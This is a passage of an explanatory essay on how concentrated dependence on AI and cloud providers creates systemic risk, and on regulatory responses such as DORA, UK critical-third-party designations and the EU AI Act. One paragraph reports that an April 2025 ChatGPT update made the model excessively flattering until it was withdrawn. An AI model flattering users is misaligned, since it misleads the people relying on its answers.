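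A month later, on November 18, 2025, many users could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude because both relied on Cloudflare, which filters and speeds up internet traffic. Cloudflare had produced a configuration file that was too large for its own software, and the software crashed. The worst of the outage lasted about three hours. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both, although a company that reached the same models through a cloud host may have been able to keep using them.

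Customers mostly waited for these services to return. This is often sensible for an outage of a few hours, since moving a system to another cloud company can take far longer than the repair.

### When a faulty update reaches everyone

A bad update can do more damage than an ordinary outage. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers around the world. The file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and the mismatch crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the file had already disabled 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, yet hospitals postponed procedures and Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights. Many machines would not start and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

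A provider that changes a hosted model can also affect all its customers at once. It can undo the change more easily than CrowdStrike could, because the model runs on computers it controls or rents, but it may find the fault harder to notice. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT and made it excessively flattering. The update had done well in most tests before release. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained. Users could see the flattery, but if a model misread payslips, the errors might go unnoticed for months.

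### Why the lack of a crisis proves little

No outage of a model provider has yet caused a systemic crisis, in finance or elsewhere. This is evidence that firms can cope with failures lasting several hours while they use AI mainly to assist their staff, but it is much weaker evidence about rarer and longer failures. If the chance of a crisis were 50 percent each year, the chance of having none in the four years since ChatGPT appeared would be only about 6 percent. It would be 66 percent if the annual risk were 10 percent, and 92 percent if the annual risk were 2 percent. The record so far therefore makes frequent crises unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish an annual risk of 10 percent from one of 2 percent.

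Even this gives the early years too much weight, because firms depended on the models less in 2023 than they do now. The outages were also short, and engineers were working to end them, while a bankruptcy or a government ban could last for months.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The clearest case so far of customers being forced to stop using an AI provider came from their own government. Anthropic had sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the military. Unlike a bank's designation as systemically important, which is based on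 how much others depend on it, this designation marks a supplier as a danger to remove.

The order gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. At the time, Claude was reportedly the only leading model in use on the military's classified networks, so no approved replacement was ready there. The war on Iran began the next day, and Palantir's Maven, the software the military used to help select targets, reportedly still ran Claude. Even the Pentagon, with its budget and a direct order from the president, could not switch immediately. The six months show only how long the government expected a replacement to take, because little is public about how many military systems have replaced Claude since then.

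The courts added to the uncertainty. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority had accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. The same ability lets a provider repair a flaw for every customer at once.

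Companies outside defense work could keep using Claude throughout, and other providers were willing to supply the Pentagon. A provider's bankruptcy could be harder to manage, because all its customers might need a replacement in the same few weeks and the remaining providers might not have the computing power to serve them.

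## Rescues and official designation, 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, started a public argument over whether the US government would financially support an AI provider. She told a Wall Street Journal conference that the federal government would provide a "backstop" to guarantee the financing of OpenAI's data centers, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won't Get a Bailout?* The same day, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* (2025) reported.

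David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But OpenAI had already asked for other help, proposing that AI data centers be made eligible for federal manufacturing incentives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

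A loan guarantee commits the government in advance to a rescue. Suppose a provider could borrow $10 billion at 9 percent on its own, or at 5 percent with a federal guarantee. The guarantee would save it $400 million a year in interest, but if the provider failed, taxpayers would owe whatever it could not repay. A manufacturing incentive also costs taxpayers money, but they don't owe more if the company fails.

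Anonymous officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and suggested in a letter accompanying the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the economy to force the government to step in. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, arguing that banks and technology giants have nothing in common in this respect because failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

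According to Storyboard18, Sacks refused a bailout on the grounds that the United States has several leading AI companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Whether they could depends partly on how much spare computing power they have. Suppose three providers each serve a third of the market and normally use 80 percent of their capacity. If one closes and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of them needs 120 percent of its capacity. With n equal providers, the rest can absorb the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than (n − 1)/n of its capacity, which is 67 percent for three providers and 80 percent for five. A cloud host could rent the failed provider's computers to the survivors, but customers would also need time to test a different model.

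### Saving the company or saving the service

A government can save a company by lending it money, guaranteeing its debts or buying its shares, as the FDIC did with Continental Illinois. The company then keeps paying its lenders, which creates the moral hazard. If the government wants to save only the service, it just has to make sure that customers can keep sending requests and getting answers, even if the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose much of what they are owed.

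Britain did something like this with Bulb, an energy supplier with more than a million customers that ran out of money in 2021. A court appointed special administrators whose main duty was to keep supplying customers, and the government lent them the money to buy energy. About a year later a rival, Octopus Energy, took over the customers.

An administrator for an AI provider would first have to pay the cloud host to keep the computers on and pay enough engineers to repair faults. The administrator would also need the legal right to keep running the model while creditors argued over who owned it. The next step would be to find a buyer or announce a closing date far enough ahead for customers to test a replacement. Bulb's administrators worked under a law written for energy suppliers. An ordinary US bankruptcy helps by pausing most debt collection, but it does not put customers' need for the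 service ahead of creditors' claims.

Keeping a provider's service running could cost much less than saving the company. Suppose a provider earns $20 billion a year and spends $30 billion, of which $12 billion goes on answering requests and $18 billion on training new models and expanding. It loses $10 billion a year, but an administrator who stopped the training and expansion would have $8 billion a year left before paying any debts. That surplus would shrink as customers left for newer models, and if answering requests cost more than customers paid, someone would have to cover the difference from the first day. A government could rule out a bailout and still help keep the service running, a possibility the statements of November 2025 did not address.

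### DORA and its 19 critical suppliers

European governments have concentrated on making failures at technology suppliers rarer and shorter. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Most of its rules bind financial firms, which must manage their technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and oversee their suppliers. DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets) designate a technology supplier as critical.

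The authorities consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how hard the supplier would be to replace. They also count reliance through a subcontractor, so a model provider could qualify even if most banks reach its model through another company's software.

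According to A-Team Insight, the authorities found candidates in registers where financial firms list their technology contracts, then assessed the suppliers with national regulators and gave each one a chance to respond. They published the first list on November 18, 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ESAs publish list of designated CTPPs*, 2025). The 19 companies on it include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, the data-center operator Equinix and the market-data company Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

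The lead overseer for each designated supplier is whichever of the three authorities covers the largest share of the assets held by the supplier's customers. It can demand information, investigate, inspect and recommend changes. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can charge it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion, that is at most $1 million a day, or roughly $180 million in total. This is about half a percent of a year's revenue, so a very large company could afford to pay it.

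A supplier may also decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. Such an order is a far more serious threat than the fine, but it would cause the disruption that DORA exists to prevent. The oversight has been fully operational only since January 2026, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), and PwC Legal found in July that the authorities had not yet taken enforcement action against any designated supplier.

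DORA already affects AI providers indirectly, through their customers. On July 31, 2026, the three authorities called for stronger governance of the technology risks that the most advanced AI models create for finance, according to EIOPA (2026), the insurance and pensions authority. In *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), the law firm Goodwin told suppliers to expect closer questions about their cybersecurity and subcontractors, and tougher contract terms where a bank uses the service for critical work. However, a contract protects only the bank that negotiates it, and a small bank may have little influence over a large provider.

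Officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, which would bring them under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in coming under it. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) likewise reported that direct oversight could happen "eventually".

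The companies may be interested because a bank's risk managers might find it easier to approve a supplier that European authorities already inspect. DORA lets a supplier that is not on the list ask to join it, but it is unclear whether banks depend on the models for enough critical work to meet its criteria. Many financial firms use OpenAI's models, but surveys in 2026 still found them using AI mostly for less important tasks.

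### The UK names nine suppliers

The UK government made its case for a similar regime in *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022), arguing that no single firm can manage the risk of many firms depending on one supplier. A bank can arrange its own backup, but it cannot see how many competitors have chosen the same one, and the supplier may refuse to tell it.

In the UK, the Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the advice of the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the test is whether disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The three regulators then oversee the supplier together.

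In January 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In a reply published in April, the Treasury said it was gathering evidence and expected to make "initial designation decisions this year" (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). It did not promise to include any AI provider.

The first designations, effective July 13, covered the European or British subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. These companies must undergo resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents (Claims Journal, 2026, *UK to Regulate Cloud Service Providers Microsoft, Google And Others*). On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock, best known for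 managing investments, also sells other financial institutions the software they use to manage theirs. None of the nine companies is a specialist AI developer. The law sets no limit on designations, though the government expects the total to stay small.

Many banks use AI models through one of the designated clouds, but this does not necessarily bring the models under oversight. The Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, limits oversight to the "systemic services" a supplier provides to the financial sector, and does not mention AI models. If the regulators treated a cloud's model-hosting service as systemic, they could require the cloud company to keep it running through a power failure or a cyberattack. But they could not order a separate company such as Anthropic to test an update more carefully, give notice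 before retiring a model or plan for its own bankruptcy. Unlike Anthropic, Google sells its models through its own cloud, but the UK designation names only the cloud subsidiary.

### "Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also has a category for systemic risk, but that category applies to models and depends mainly on what they can do. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest this presumption.

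A common estimate of training operations is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens),

where the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Two invented models show how far this test can diverge from DORA's.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 30 billion |
| Training text | 20 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
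| Training operations | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Customers | A few research laboratories | 3,000 EU banks, which use it to check payments |
| Time to replace it | A day | Six months |
| Presumed to pose systemic risk under the AI Act | Yes | No |
| Developer a likely candidate under DORA | No | Yes |

An outage of Model A would inconvenience a few scientists, while an outage of Model B could stop payments across Europe. Yet Model B's developer used too little computing power to trigger the presumption. The European Commission can also place a model in the category for other reasons, including its reach, and it presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. With 3,000 banks as users, Model B would still fall short of that threshold, because the test counts users regardless of how they use the model.

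The duties differ too. The developer of a model in the Act's category must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft and attack. Meeting these duties could reveal a dangerous flaw before it reaches customers, but none requires the developer to keep a backup running or plan for its own insolvency. Model A still belongs in the category because it might help someone design a weapon, even if no bank ever used it.

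### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no direct equivalent of the DORA list. A 1962 law lets bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks, but the regulators have no authority over the same companies' work for hospitals. The European and British regimes have the same limit because they cover only finance.

*Systemically Important Technology*, the law review article that adapts bank regulators' tests to technology firms, proposes a wider approach, with a formal process for designating such firms and a stability council. Finance already has a similar body, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and its members include the heads of the main financial regulators. They can vote to place a nonbank financial company under stricter supervision. A technology council could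 include officials responsible for health, energy and defense, who together might notice that their sectors all depend on one provider.

Ball and Ramakrishnan made a different case for focusing on companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They argued that training computation is becoming a poorer guide to a model's abilities, partly because developers now also use a lot of computing power while a model works on an answer. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, such as how well it guards its models and how it uses them internally before release. They suggested that rules could instead apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, which would spare small firms.

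This would deal with bankruptcy better than the AI Act does, because the Act designates models rather than the companies that could go bankrupt. But spending measures dependence no better than training computation does. The developer of Model B might spend too little to qualify, so a council concerned with outages would still have to find out who uses the model and how quickly they could replace it.

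### Three objections to designation

Critics worry that officially designating a company will persuade investors that the government would never let it fail. But neither DORA nor the UK regime offers designated suppliers money or a guarantee. Investors can also come to expect a rescue without any designation. The US government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984 although the bank had not been designated, and the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG in 2008, five years before the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated it.

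The objection still has some merit. Unlike a systemically important bank, a critical technology supplier does not have to hold extra capital. If a designated AI provider ran out of money and no one had planned for this, a rescue might be the only quick way to keep its service running, even if officials had ruled one out. A plan for an administrator to take over the service would do more to reduce expectations of a rescue than another promise not to pay for one.

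Another concern is that designation will protect the largest companies from competition. Banks may treat the label as a seal of approval and avoid suppliers without one, which would make the designated companies even harder to replace. AI developers' interest in DORA fits that concern. Compliance costs are unlikely to protect the largest companies, because small rivals that are not designated do not have to pay them.

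The US council's experience suggests the opposite. MetLife, an insurer, sued to overturn its designation and won in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely the company was to run into trouble. General Electric's finance arm sold much of its business and left the list the same year. Both companies evidently saw designation as a burden, but it exposed them to bank-style supervision, which costs far more than inspections and resilience tests. Regulators can also lift a company's designation once customers have real alternatives, and HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* sets out a process for doing so.

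The last objection, reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026), is that regulators' control over the cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. The engineers who decide when to update a system may work for the parent company in the United States. DORA requires a critical supplier from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. If it does not, financial firms can no longer use it. European inspectors can also visit sites abroad, but only if the supplier consents and the local authorities do not object.

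The EU and the UK have each designated some US companies directly, and Bloomberg L.P. is on both lists. UK and EU regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so a provider would find it harder to give them different accounts of the same outage. These measures would not help much if the US government ordered a provider to cut off foreign customers. European regulators could only prepare for that by making sure their banks had tested an alternative.
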